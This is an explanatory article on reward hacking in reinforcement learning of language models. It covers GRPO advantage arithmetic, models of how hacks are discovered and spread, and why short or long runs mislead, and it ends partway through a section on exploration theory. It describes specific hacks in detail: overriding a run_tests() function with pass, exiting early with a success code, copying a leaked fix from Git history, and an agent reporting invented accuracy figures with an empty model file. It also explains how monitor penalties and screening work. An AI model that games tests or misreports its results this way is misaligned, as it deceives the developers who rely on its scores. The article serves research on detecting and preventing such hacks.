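# Late discovery of reward hacks in long-episode reinforcement learning, and why short training runs can mislead

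## Background: reinforcement learning, reward hacks and the two lengths that matter

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic process scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, after a model has learned to write by predicting text, to improve the model's ability at mathematics, programming and tasks that take many actions in a row.

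The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a model sometimes learns to earn it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some hacks appear within the first few updates to the weights. Others stay absent for a long stretch of training and then take over within a few dozen updates, so a short test of a remedy can end before the hack has appeared.

### The training loop

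A training run repeats one short cycle, often hundreds of times. In a small example, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on programming puzzles from LeetCode, and published the settings in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

Each training step starts with 16 puzzles. The model writes 16 answers to each, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. This gives 256 rollouts, a rollout being one attempt by the model at one task. The software runs the code from each rollout against a set of tests and awards 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes every test, for a maximum of 3.5. It then changes the model's weights slightly and discards the rollouts, and the next step uses new ones from the updated model. Wong and colleagues run 400 steps, or 102,400 rollouts, which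 takes the model through the 992 training puzzles about six and a half times.

Tests are only one possible source of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes two others, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer and an AI judge that grades answers directly. All three can be flawed. Tests look the most objective, but they cover only the behavior that someone thought to check.

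This loop never shows the model a correct answer to copy. Apart from a small term that pulls the model back toward its starting point, the weights change only in response to the model's own outputs. A trick that appears in none of the 256 rollouts therefore gets no reward at that step, even if the scorer would have rated it highly. This is why the model can discover a hack late in training.

A reward of 3.5 means little without a baseline to compare it with. If the model already solves a puzzle every time, another correct answer adds no information, but on a puzzle it nearly always fails, the same 3.5 is very informative. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method that takes less computation, Group Relative Policy Optimization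 (GRPO), which uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline. Wong and colleagues use GRPO, as do many open experiments on reward hacking.

GRPO compares each rollout's score with the average of its group of 16. The update makes answers like it more likely if it scores above the average and less likely if it scores below, and leaves it alone if it matches. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the effect as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same credit, so the update does not single out the line of a program that earned the reward. It also does not distinguish a program that solves the puzzle from one that only gets past the tests. Both score 3.5, and if the other fifteen rollouts fail the puzzle,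 either one scores far above the group average.

### What counts as a reward hack

A reward hack is behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, let $r^{*}(x,y)$ be the value of the output by the developers' real standard and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the reward that the software computes. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model toward outputs with higher $\tilde r$ but lower $r^{*}$.

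Wong and colleagues deliberately left such a flaw in their coding environment. Each puzzle ends with a note that the software will evaluate the solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`. The environment has its own `run_tests()`, which holds the real tests, but if the model's answer also defines one, the model's version replaces it and the scorer calls that instead. The model's version can contain only `pass`, the Python instruction to do nothing. Because it raises no error, the scorer records a perfect result, and a program that solves nothing earns the full 3.5.

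The only sign of this possibility in the prompt is the function's name. During training, the models still found several variants. Some answers printed the test values without checking them, some tested only the simple examples in the puzzle's text, and some contained tests written to agree with the model's own wrong solution. Wong and colleagues also run every answer against the real tests, and they count it as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones. Other coding environments allow cruder hacks, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes one in which an answer can end the program with the exit code for success before any test runs.

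Wang and colleagues also use the term for padding answers with extra words or flattering the user. The model doesn't have to discover these habits during training. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment in which the model can earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The untrained model already does so some of the time, and the rate climbs with training. Late discovery is a problem with hacks like the `run_tests()` trick, which the model hardly ever tries at the start.

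### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is any change to training meant to reduce reward hacking. The most direct is to close the loophole, for instance by running the tests somewhere the model's code cannot access them. This requires knowing about the flaw, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that better scoring can be very difficult or expensive to build. But Wong and colleagues insist that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the environment.

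Two others rely on a monitor, a second system that flags rollouts that look like hacks. The monitor may be another language model acting as judge, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The first method is a penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged rollout. Wong and colleagues usually set the penalty to 3.0, the reward for correctness, so a flagged hack earns the same 0.5 as any wrong program.

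The second use is to drop flagged rollouts from the update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. A dropped rollout takes no part in the comparison within its group and adds nothing to the reward-driven weight change, so training pushes the model neither toward the hack nor away from it.

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions but not the reward. During training, the prompt permits or even requests the hack, and developers remove that text for ordinary use. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, reads "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Developers hope the model will associate hacking with the permission instead of learning it as a general habit.

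Wichers and colleagues tested this last method only in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from a fixed set of written examples, and left reinforcement learning to later work. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also say that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and warn that a user who types something close to the training prompt can bring the behaviour back.

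Countermeasures start to act on hacks at different times. Closing a loophole works from the first training step. A penalty for hacking, or a rule for dropping hacks, has nothing to act on until the model produces a hack, and every flag before then is a false alarm. Wong and colleagues typically set their monitors to flag about 5% of innocent answers. Penalizing those answers disturbs training from the start, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would stop a real hack. Inoculation prompting is different because the prompt may make the hack appear earlier. The prompts in *Shallow Beliefs*, for instance, contain a worked example of the early-exit trick.

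### Episode length and run length

In reinforcement learning, "long" can describe a training run with many weight updates or an episode in which the agent takes many actions. These two lengths are unrelated, but they are easily confused, especially because people call both a weight update and an action a "step".

Run length is the number of training steps in a run. Episode length is the number of actions or turns the model takes in one rollout. The coding experiments of Wong and colleagues have a run length of 400 steps and an episode length of one, because the model writes a single answer of at most 1,536 tokens and the software scores it. Lambert contrasts this arrangement, in which the whole answer counts as one action with one reward, with agents that call tools, execute code and browse the web, so that a rollout contains many separate decisions with separate consequences. An agent might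 take 200 turns to repair a fault in a large software project. Training that agent for 60 steps would be a short run with long episodes.

A long episode takes more computing time than a short one, so a fixed budget covers fewer training steps when episodes are longer. Even with single-answer episodes and a small model, each run by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on an Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip. They repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in a different order. To see what happened after step 400, they extended only one group of runs, to 800 steps, and they give the budget as the reason for not extending the others. Researchers who train agents face the same choice, but each step costs them much more.

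A short run may also differ from the opening of a long one. Wong and colleagues vary the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. It rises over the first 10 steps and then falls along a cosine curve, which usually reaches its lowest point at the last planned step. At step 60, the learning rate would then be near its minimum in a run planned for 60 steps but still close to its peak in one planned for 400. To see what the first 60 steps of a long run look like, a team has to plan the long run and stop it early.

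### Discovery, spread and onset

Three terms describe how a hack emerges. Discovery is the first rollout in which the model tries a hack and gets the reward for it. An attempt alone does not count. In the coding environment, a model can write its own `run_tests()` and then submit a solution that fails even those tests. Wong and colleagues classify such answers as attempted hacks. These answers earn no more than any other wrong program, so GRPO does not favour them over other failures.

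A single discovery of a hack will not show up on a chart of average reward, because one rewarded hack among 256 rollouts is 0.4% of a training step. The hack then spreads, going from rare to common as repeated updates make it more likely.

Onset is the first training step at which hacking passes some stated share of rollouts, usually one half. The share is a convention, and the onset step for a given run depends on which share is chosen. Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers (they add a second condition for runs in which correct answers all but vanish). When hacking breaks out in their runs, the models are solving about 35% of the puzzles, so a run can meet this rule when hacks make up little more than a third of all rollouts, some steps before it would meet a one-half rule. The difference is small when hacking spreads quickly, but it matters more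 when comparing onset steps between studies that use different rules.

Discovery depends on chance because the model has to find the hack through random variation. Wong and colleagues note that hacking can emerge earlier or later from run to run. Onset cannot come before discovery, so it also depends on chance.

Suppose a team trains a coding agent whose test software has a flaw the agent can exploit. The team suspects there is a flaw but doesn't know exactly where, so it adds a monitor and penalizes flagged rollouts. Episodes are long, and the budget covers 60 training steps. The team has a sample of rollouts from every step read by hand, and none contains a hack. The agent's scores on real tasks rise, and the team reports that the penalty works. But suppose several runs of the same agent on the same tasks, with the same flaw and no penalty, had also shown no hacking before step 90. The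 team would then have seen no hacks in its 60 steps even without the penalty, so its result is not evidence that the penalty works.

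## How a hack spreads once it has been rewarded

A single rewarded hack changes the weights only slightly, so the hack is still rare at the next training step. How long it stays rare depends on how much each rewarded hack changes the weights and how often one occurs.

### How hard one rewarded hack pushes

GRPO converts the rewards in a group into advantages. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

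where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. The sign of the advantage gives the direction of the push on the rollout's probability, and its size gives the strength.

Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 hacks and earns 1, and the other 15 fail and earn 0. The mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The hack's advantage is then 0.9375/0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. The scale of the reward cancels out, so the rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 that Wong and colleagues use give the same advantages.

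Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, give the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts earn 1, it comes to

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

for the rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. Multiplying $A^{+}$ by $k$ gives the total positive push in the group, $\sqrt{k(n-k)}$. The total negative push has the same size. For a group of 16 the numbers are:

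| Hacks in the group | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each other rollout | Total positive push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

A rollout gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group that hacks, but the group as a whole pushes the policy hardest toward hacking when half of its rollouts hack. If none or all of them hack, every reward is the same and the group gives no push.

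Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Lambert points out that it enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks for reasoning models, credits the division with keeping a usable signal when rewards are sparse. This helps a model learn from its first correct answer to a hard problem, and it reinforces a rare hack in the same way.

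Some software doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares GRPO with one such variant, Dr. GRPO, in which the advantage is $r_i - \bar r$. A lone hack among 16 then gets +0.94, and the total push is 0.94 with one hack and 4 with eight. One hack therefore gives less than a quarter of the maximum push, compared with nearly half when the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. The way the software computes the standard deviation makes a smaller difference. The sample version, which *SPPO* (2026) uses in its derivation, would change +3.87 and −0.26 to +3.75 and −0.25.

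### A simplified model of the growth curve

The derivation below relies on simplifying assumptions and is not a published result. On each prompt, the policy (the model being trained) either hacks and earns a reward of 1 or fails and earns 0. The probability of hacking, $p$, is the same for every prompt.

Training moves the log-odds of hacking, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each unit of advantage on a hack raises $\theta$ by $1-p$, and each unit of negative advantage on a failure raises it by $p$. For a group with $k$ hacks the contributions add up to

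$$kA^{+}(1-p) + (n-k)\,|A^{-}|\,p = \sqrt{k(n-k)}\,\big[(1-p)+p\big] = \sqrt{k(n-k)}$$

which is the total positive push from the table. Let $\eta$ be a constant that stands for the learning rate, and let $t$ count training steps. On average, then,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

While $p$ is far below $1/n$, most groups contain no hack and contribute nothing. About $np$ of the groups contain exactly one, and each of those gives a push of $\sqrt{n-1}$. So $\theta$ rises at a rate proportional to $p$, and $p$ itself grows as

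$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \eta\sqrt{n-1}\;p^{2}$$

The time for a hack to go from $p_0$ to one half is roughly $1/(\eta\sqrt{n-1}\,p_0)$, so a hack that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

Once most groups contain a hack, $k$ stays close to $np$ and the push becomes $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Solving for the time to one half gives

$$T = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} \approx \frac{2}{\eta\sqrt{p_0}}$$

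In this range, a hack that is ten times rarer at the start takes only about three times as long to spread. With groups of 16, the regime changes at a hack rate of around 1/16, or 6%. Fewer than 2% of groups contain a hack when the hack rate is 0.1%, compared with nearly two thirds when it is 6%.

Growth proportional to $p^2$ is slower at first than exponential growth, and then faster. The time left until onset is proportional to $1/p$, so halfway to onset the hack is only about twice as frequent as it was at the start. For example, if a hack starts at 0.1% of rollouts in a run with 256 rollouts per step, it appears about once every four steps at first and about once every two steps halfway to onset. Someone reading samples of rollouts would be unlikely to notice the change.

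The simplified model follows the average update and ignores chance, which matters most when a step contains zero or one hack. It has no clipping (a limit on how far one update can move a rollout's probability) and no term pulling the policy back toward its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 and keeps the starting policy in the equations. In that analysis, under mild assumptions, the probability of earning reward settles at a fixed level above the starting policy's, whereas in the simplified model it would rise to 1. The simplified model also leaves out honest ways to earn reward, which matters a lot.

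### A test with planted words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from May, reports an experiment simple enough to compare with this model. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. They prompted it for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded any story containing a particular word that the prompt did not mention. They tried six words in separate runs. A rollout counts as a hack if its story contains the word, so identifying hacks requires no judgment.

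The first three columns of the table below are Prime Intellect's figures. The last two come from the version of the simplified model that divides by the standard deviation, with its time scale set to match the "midnight" run at 18 steps.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% | Simplified model, groups of 8 | Simplified model, one group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 153 | 84 |
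| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 79 | 50 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 54 | 37 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prime Intellect describes the relationship between starting frequency and speed of spread as log-linear above about 1%, with each doubling of the starting frequency saving 3 to 5 steps, and says that it flattens below 1%. The results fit the log-linear part. "Forgotten" starts five times as common as "midnight", or 2.3 doublings, and reaches 50% seven steps sooner, which is about three steps per doubling. But only these two runs support the rule, because "whisper" was above 50% before training started.

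Below 1% the table gets steeper. Going from "midnight" down to "ocean" adds 26 steps over 1.7 halvings, or about 15 steps per halving, and the single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55. Only "copper" and "ocean", at 45 and 44 steps, look flat. Prime Intellect attributes the low end to an early "search" phase that dominates the total time when the word is rare. Under that explanation the curve should also get steeper, so "flattens" may just be a poor choice of word.

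The flat pair probably means very little. The post does not give the sample size for the starting frequencies, but all six percentages fit counts out of 640 stories: 1 for "Tuesday", 2 for "copper", 3 for "ocean", then 10, 50 and 535. If those are the counts, the sample is too small to show whether "copper" or "ocean" was more common, and the true rate of "Tuesday" could have been anywhere from a few thousandths of a percent to almost 0.9%.

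The word "search" can also mislead. At 0.16% and 128 stories per step, the first "Tuesday" should appear after about five or six steps. Strictly speaking, then, discovery happened early in that run, and most of the remaining 95 steps were the slow part of the spread, when rewarded stories appeared only occasionally.

The simplified model gets the general shape right but not the numbers. With one group of 128 it comes reasonably close, but with groups of 8 it is much too slow for the rare words and too fast for the common one. The post doesn't give the settings the researchers used. Prime Intellect's customer guide, *End-to-End Training Run*, pairs a batch of 128 with 8 rollouts per prompt, and Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms* describes a default advantage without the division. Without the division, the simplified model's waits are roughly proportional to $1/p$ over the whole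 range of rare hacks, and the five waits are 165, 83, 56, 18 and 4 steps. So if the runs used these defaults, the model fits badly.

One likely reason is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimizers such as AdamW divide each weight's change by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak signal moves the weights further than the model predicts. If this compensation were complete, the log-odds would rise at a constant rate, and each doubling of the starting frequency would save the same number of steps. The two words with starting frequencies between 1% and 10% come close to this, with log-odds that rise by 0.22 and 0.23 per step. The rate is about half that for "copper" and "ocean", and about a quarter for "Tuesday". Rare hacks therefore still seem to be slowed by steps in which they never appear, even with an optimizer that compensates for weak signals.

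The definition of a step could also matter. According to Prime Intellect's current documentation, the trainer discards rollouts with zero advantage and, by default, collects replacements until the batch is full. Under that rule, a step early in a run can involve many more than 128 stories. The documentation may postdate the experiment, and the post does not mention this.

The post gives one number for each word and no spread across repeats, so these appear to be single runs. Prime Intellect says its demonstration cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes. At that price, ten runs for each of the six words would have cost under $40. The post also comes from a company that sells hosted training, and it announces free credits for people who run such experiments on the company's platform.

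Its claim that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks goes further than the data, in which the rarest word appeared in about one story in 640. In the simplified model, any nonzero probability eventually grows, but a hack tried once in a million rollouts would take thousands of steps to earn its first reward, and other training could change its probability in the meantime. *SimHack* (2026) found that a higher initial hacking rate does not necessarily lead to earlier onset, and that changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the training tasks can shift onset markedly for the same starting model.

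### The takeoff

Prime Intellect followed another planted word, "silver", through runs in which the model also had a real writing task. Its researchers divide the spread into three phases. In the baseline phase, the share of responses containing "silver" and the variance of the hidden reward within groups both stay near zero. The share then ramps up to about half over roughly 20 steps. In the last phase, which they call liftoff, the share stays above half, and the variance falls back to zero as all the responses come to contain the word.

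In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within 0 to 2 steps of liftoff, when "silver" was in 34% to 58% of responses. This timing is almost unavoidable. The variance of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, and the researchers define liftoff as passing one half. The curve is flat near its top, so at 34% the variance is already 90% of its maximum. The peak therefore gives no advance warning, because by then a simple count would already find the word in about half of the responses.

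The evidence for the late part of the curve also goes beyond a single run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started GRPO from a model in which supervised fine-tuning had already made the hack common, and repeated the training with five random seeds. On average, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both shares moved in the same direction in all five runs. Because the hack was already so common at the start, there was no slow phase, and it took over almost completely within each run's 320 rollouts (20 rounds of 16 responses).

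Other habits can spread along with the hack, because GRPO gives every token of a rewarded answer the same credit. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", a word with no natural place in a forest story, nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points each. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The researchers think the model had moved to stories that were more adventure than fairy tale, in which a weekday could appear. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since copper keys and copper leaves already suit a forest story.

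### Why an honest reward that can still improve slows the hack

Real training tasks usually offer an honest way to earn reward, and a hack has to compete with it. If five rollouts in the earlier group of 16 solve the puzzle honestly, one hacks and ten fail, all six successes earn the same reward, and each gets an advantage of $\sqrt{10/6}$, or +1.29. This is a third of the +3.87 that the hack gets when all the others fail. The five honest solutions together also have five times the hack's advantage. If all fifteen others solve the puzzle, the hack's advantage is zero.

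In this kind of environment, hacking gains most on puzzles the model cannot solve, so it gains less as the model learns to solve more puzzles honestly. Once honest progress stops, rollouts that hack are the only ones with a positive advantage on the puzzles that remain unsolved.

Prime Intellect tested the competition directly in the "silver" runs. The model had to write a short text, about the benefits of exercise for example, and follow rules such as using no commas, writing exactly five sentences and starting each one with a different letter. The reward combined the score on these rules with a hidden reward for "silver":

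$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}$$

The prompt and the hidden reward stayed the same, and the researchers varied only how they computed the visible score.

| How the visible score worked | What happened to it | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | at 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | at 1.0 from the start | 51 |
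| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack took over soonest when the honest reward, the visible score, was out of reach, later when that score was already perfect, and latest in a run where it could improve gradually. The researchers attribute this order to competition for a limited signal. Each rollout provides little information beyond whether it did better or worse than its group, and when the visible score varies between rollouts, it accounts for much of that information. When every rollout has the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, only the hidden reward can separate them.

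When the software divides by the standard deviation, the size of the effect is easy to compute. Suppose $w$ is one half and one response in 16 contains "silver". If all the visible scores are equal, the gap in advantage between that response and the others is 4.13. If the visible scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the "silver" bonus adds only 3.18 to the gap, because the group's scores are more spread out. Without the division, the gap does not shrink, so the slowdown would need another cause, perhaps an optimizer that scales down all changes when honest learning is producing large ones.

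The 39-step difference between the fastest and slowest runs is unlikely to be luck, but the differences between the middle rows are less certain. With only one run each, we can't distinguish 47 from 51, or probably 51 from 58. In a related experiment with the same word and model, the run without a system prompt took off at step 64. If it had the same settings as the run that averaged over all the rules, which took off at step 58, the six-step difference is a rough estimate of the noise.

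That related experiment tested system prompts. One told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors, which should have steered it away from "silver". With this prompt, the 1B model hacked at step 41 rather than 64, and a 3B version hacked at step 53 rather than 66. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made the models more likely to use the word. A third prompt gave the model permission to optimize for any scoring pattern. With it, the 1B model hacked at step 51 rather than 64, but the 3B model did not hack within 100 steps. Each condition had only one run, so the permission result could easily be noise.

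A stricter task can backfire in a similar way. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word in the response could contain the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. But the rule also excluded many ordinary words, which lowered the visible score the model could realistically reach. Once that score stopped rising, the model took up "silver" more readily than before.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the same idea in coding runs, where hacking first declines as the model learns to solve problems, then returns. It varied the amount of honest reward in two ways. The first test used easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, kept solving them honestly and did not return to hacking, but Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which solved fewer problems, did. The second test kept the original problems but capped the number of correct rollouts that could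 contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower.

The cap is the cleaner of the two tests, because making the problems easier changes more than the supply of reward. Its result differs from Prime Intellect's, where an easy task sped up the hack, because the hacks are rewarded differently. Using the word "silver" adds a bonus to the honest score, so it increases the reward even when the honest score is perfect. In a coding environment like that of Wong and colleagues, a hack receives the same reward as a correct solution, so it gains nothing on a puzzle that the model always solves. Easy tasks should therefore protect against hacks that replace the honest solution, but not against hacks that add to its reward.

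## What long episodes do to the time of first discovery

The growth curves above start from a hack that the model already tries occasionally. The model must first find the hack, and simple probability gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

### Discovery as a waiting time

Suppose every episode has the same small probability $p$ of containing a rewarded hack, and every training step uses $N$ episodes. (This is another simplified model, not a published result.) The chance that a run of $T$ steps passes without a discovery is

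$$(1-p)^{NT} \approx e^{-pNT}$$

and the mean wait is $1/p$ episodes, or $1/(pN)$ steps.

If a hack turns up in one episode in 100,000 ($p = 0.00001$) and a run has 32 episodes per step, the mean wait for the first discovery is 1/0.00032, or about 3,100 steps. The chance of not discovering it in the first 500 steps is $e^{-0.16}$, or about 85%.

The wait also varies widely between runs, and changing only the random seed can move discovery by thousands of steps. One run in ten would find this hack within about 330 steps, half would find it within 2,200, and one in ten would take more than 7,200.

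The mean wait is 100,000 episodes, however many episodes each step contains. The single-answer runs of Wong and colleagues use 102,400 rollouts over 400 steps, which would give them a 64% chance of finding the same hack. *SimHack* supports the direction of this effect. In its 325 runs on LeetCode puzzles, with 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt, onset came sooner with more rollouts. More rollouts also help a hack spread once the model has found it, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from earlier discovery.

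The weak point of the formula is the constant $p$, the chance of a rewarded attempt. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the model tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the model wrote real assertions that its own solutions could not pass. When hacking returned, from about step 25, the model used print statements that always pass. Counting attempts before training would therefore have given an estimate of $p$ that was far too high.

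### More actions, more chances, longer chains

An agent that takes 200 actions in an episode has 200 chances to try a hack that needs only one action. If the chance per action is $q$ and the episode has $L$ actions, the chance per episode is $1-(1-q)^L$, which is close to $qL$ when $qL$ is small. With $q = 0.00001$ and 200 actions, this is about 0.2%. At 32 episodes per training step, the mean wait for the first hack is about 16 steps, compared with about 3,100 steps if each episode had one action.

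Some hacks that turn up in practice are nearly this short. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, lists two from a coding run that each take a command or two: searching the Git history for the commit with the correct fix, and downloading the project's source code from GitHub.

With long episodes, a policy finds a hack like this in fewer training steps but not with less compute. If compute is proportional to the number of actions, one 200-action episode uses as much compute as 200 single-action episodes and contains the same number of chances to find the hack.

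Suppose the hack needs four particular actions, each of which the agent chooses 5% of the time. The chance that one attempt succeeds is $0.05^4$, or about 0.0006%. How a long episode changes that chance depends on which other actions the agent can take between the four without ruining the attempt.

| What the environment allows in a 200-action episode | Chance per episode | Mean wait at 32 episodes per step |
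|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 0.0006% | 5,000 steps |
| The four actions in a row, starting anywhere | 0.12% | about 25 steps |
| The four in order, with anything in between | 99% | found in the first step |

The surprising result in the last row arises because an action with a 5% chance comes up about ten times in 200 actions, so a sequence of four such actions in order is almost certain to appear. If each action has a 0.1% chance instead, the chance of the sequence appearing falls to about 0.006%, and halving the episode to 100 actions cuts it by another factor of fifteen. For a hack of this type, long episodes speed up discovery even per unit of compute.

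The top row describes hacks that one wrong move makes impossible for the rest of the episode, or that work only at submission. A longer episode gives no extra attempts at these hacks and takes more compute, so discovery comes later. The common claim that long episodes delay discovery is true of hacks like these, but not of hacks in general.

Multiplying the four probabilities also assumes that the agent picks each action independently, but an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. The agent read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never opened the model file. It then wrote plausible accuracy figures and an empty file. Once the agent had read the script, the later actions were more than 5% likely, so the whole chain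 was much more likely than the product suggests.

Some hacks only become available late in an episode. If a loophole opens after 100 honest actions, and the agent gets each of them right 97% of the time, it reaches the loophole in about 5% of episodes. If it gets each action right 99% of the time, it reaches the loophole in about 37% of episodes. Improving at the real task makes the hack almost eight times as likely, so $p$ rises during training even before any rollout has earned a reward from the hack.

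*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent trajectories (records of whole episodes), of which 314 contained reward hacking. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a trajectory and the median first success at 76%, after a stretch of legitimate work. A team that caps the number of turns to save money may therefore remove many of the occasions on which its agent would have hacked. However, the figures probably exaggerate how late hacking occurs, because an agent has little left to do after a successful hack, so the hack will tend to fall near the end of the record wherever it came in the task.

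An agent can also discover a hack and exploit it again within one episode, with no change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave already trained models ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried between games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the study's five models hacked in this setup, and the researchers ran each of those three 20 times. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the solution. After hacking once, a model almost always hacked again. In training, an episode like that would score far higher than one with a single lucky win, so a long episode with memory could give one discovery a larger reward.

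### Fewer episodes, shared credit and scarce honest reward

Long episodes take a lot of time and compute. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on software repair, terminal work, office tasks and feature development. When they screened coding tasks for difficulty, they allowed up to 150 actions and 90 minutes per episode. Each weight update used 256 episodes, with eight attempts at each of 32 tasks.

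Their balanced batches drew those 32 tasks equally from the four kinds of work. The agent therefore has 64 chances per step to find a loophole that exists only in feature development. If it finds the loophole once in 100,000 feature-development episodes, the first discovery takes about 1,600 steps on average. Agent runs are often much shorter; *Agent Lightning v1.0* reports its results at steps 128 and 208.

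GRPO gives every token in an episode equal credit, which matters more when the episode is long. If the agent reads the leaked fix with one command out of 200, the update reinforces all 200. This doesn't delay the first discovery, but it may take several rewarded episodes for training to favor the one command they have in common. How the software divides credit also affects ordinary learning. *Agent Lightning v1.0* compared three ways of weighting the pieces of a long rollout under the same GRPO objective, and validation reward at step 128 ranged from 33.1% to 38.2%.

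Honest solutions are often scarce on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran eight attempts at each feature-development task before training, and all eight failed on 82.66% of the usable tasks. The model gets no training signal from a task while every attempt in the group scores zero. If the first success is a hack, training reinforces it and has no honest solution to reinforce instead.

In their comparison of two ways of choosing tasks, the number of discoveries followed the number of attempts. Uniform sampling spent most of its episodes on unsolved tasks and had solved 33 of them by step 25. A scheduler that reserved a quarter of the episodes for unsolved tasks solved 15. If both runs used the standard batch of 256, uniform sampling made roughly 5,300 attempts on unsolved tasks and solved one per 160 attempts, while the scheduler made roughly 1,600 and solved one per 110. With counts this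 small, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

The scheduler postpones discovery on unsolved tasks by visiting them less often. After a discovery, it would probably visit the task more often, because a task with one success moves into a pool that the scheduler samples by recent success rate, with a preference for rates around 25%. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a task solved in one attempt out of eight gets about 80 times the weight of a task solved in all eight. The scheduler uses only the score, so it would treat a task whose loophole the agent has just found like one the agent is starting to solve legitimately.

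### What exploration theory adds

The combination lock is a standard example of this difficulty in reinforcement learning. A learner has to choose the right action several times in a row and gets a reward only at the end. With 20 possible actions and four positions, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, so a learner that picks at random needs 160,000 attempts on average. The odds are the same as for the four-action hack, because a random pick from 20 actions has a 5% chance of being right. Each further position multiplies the average number of attempts by 20.

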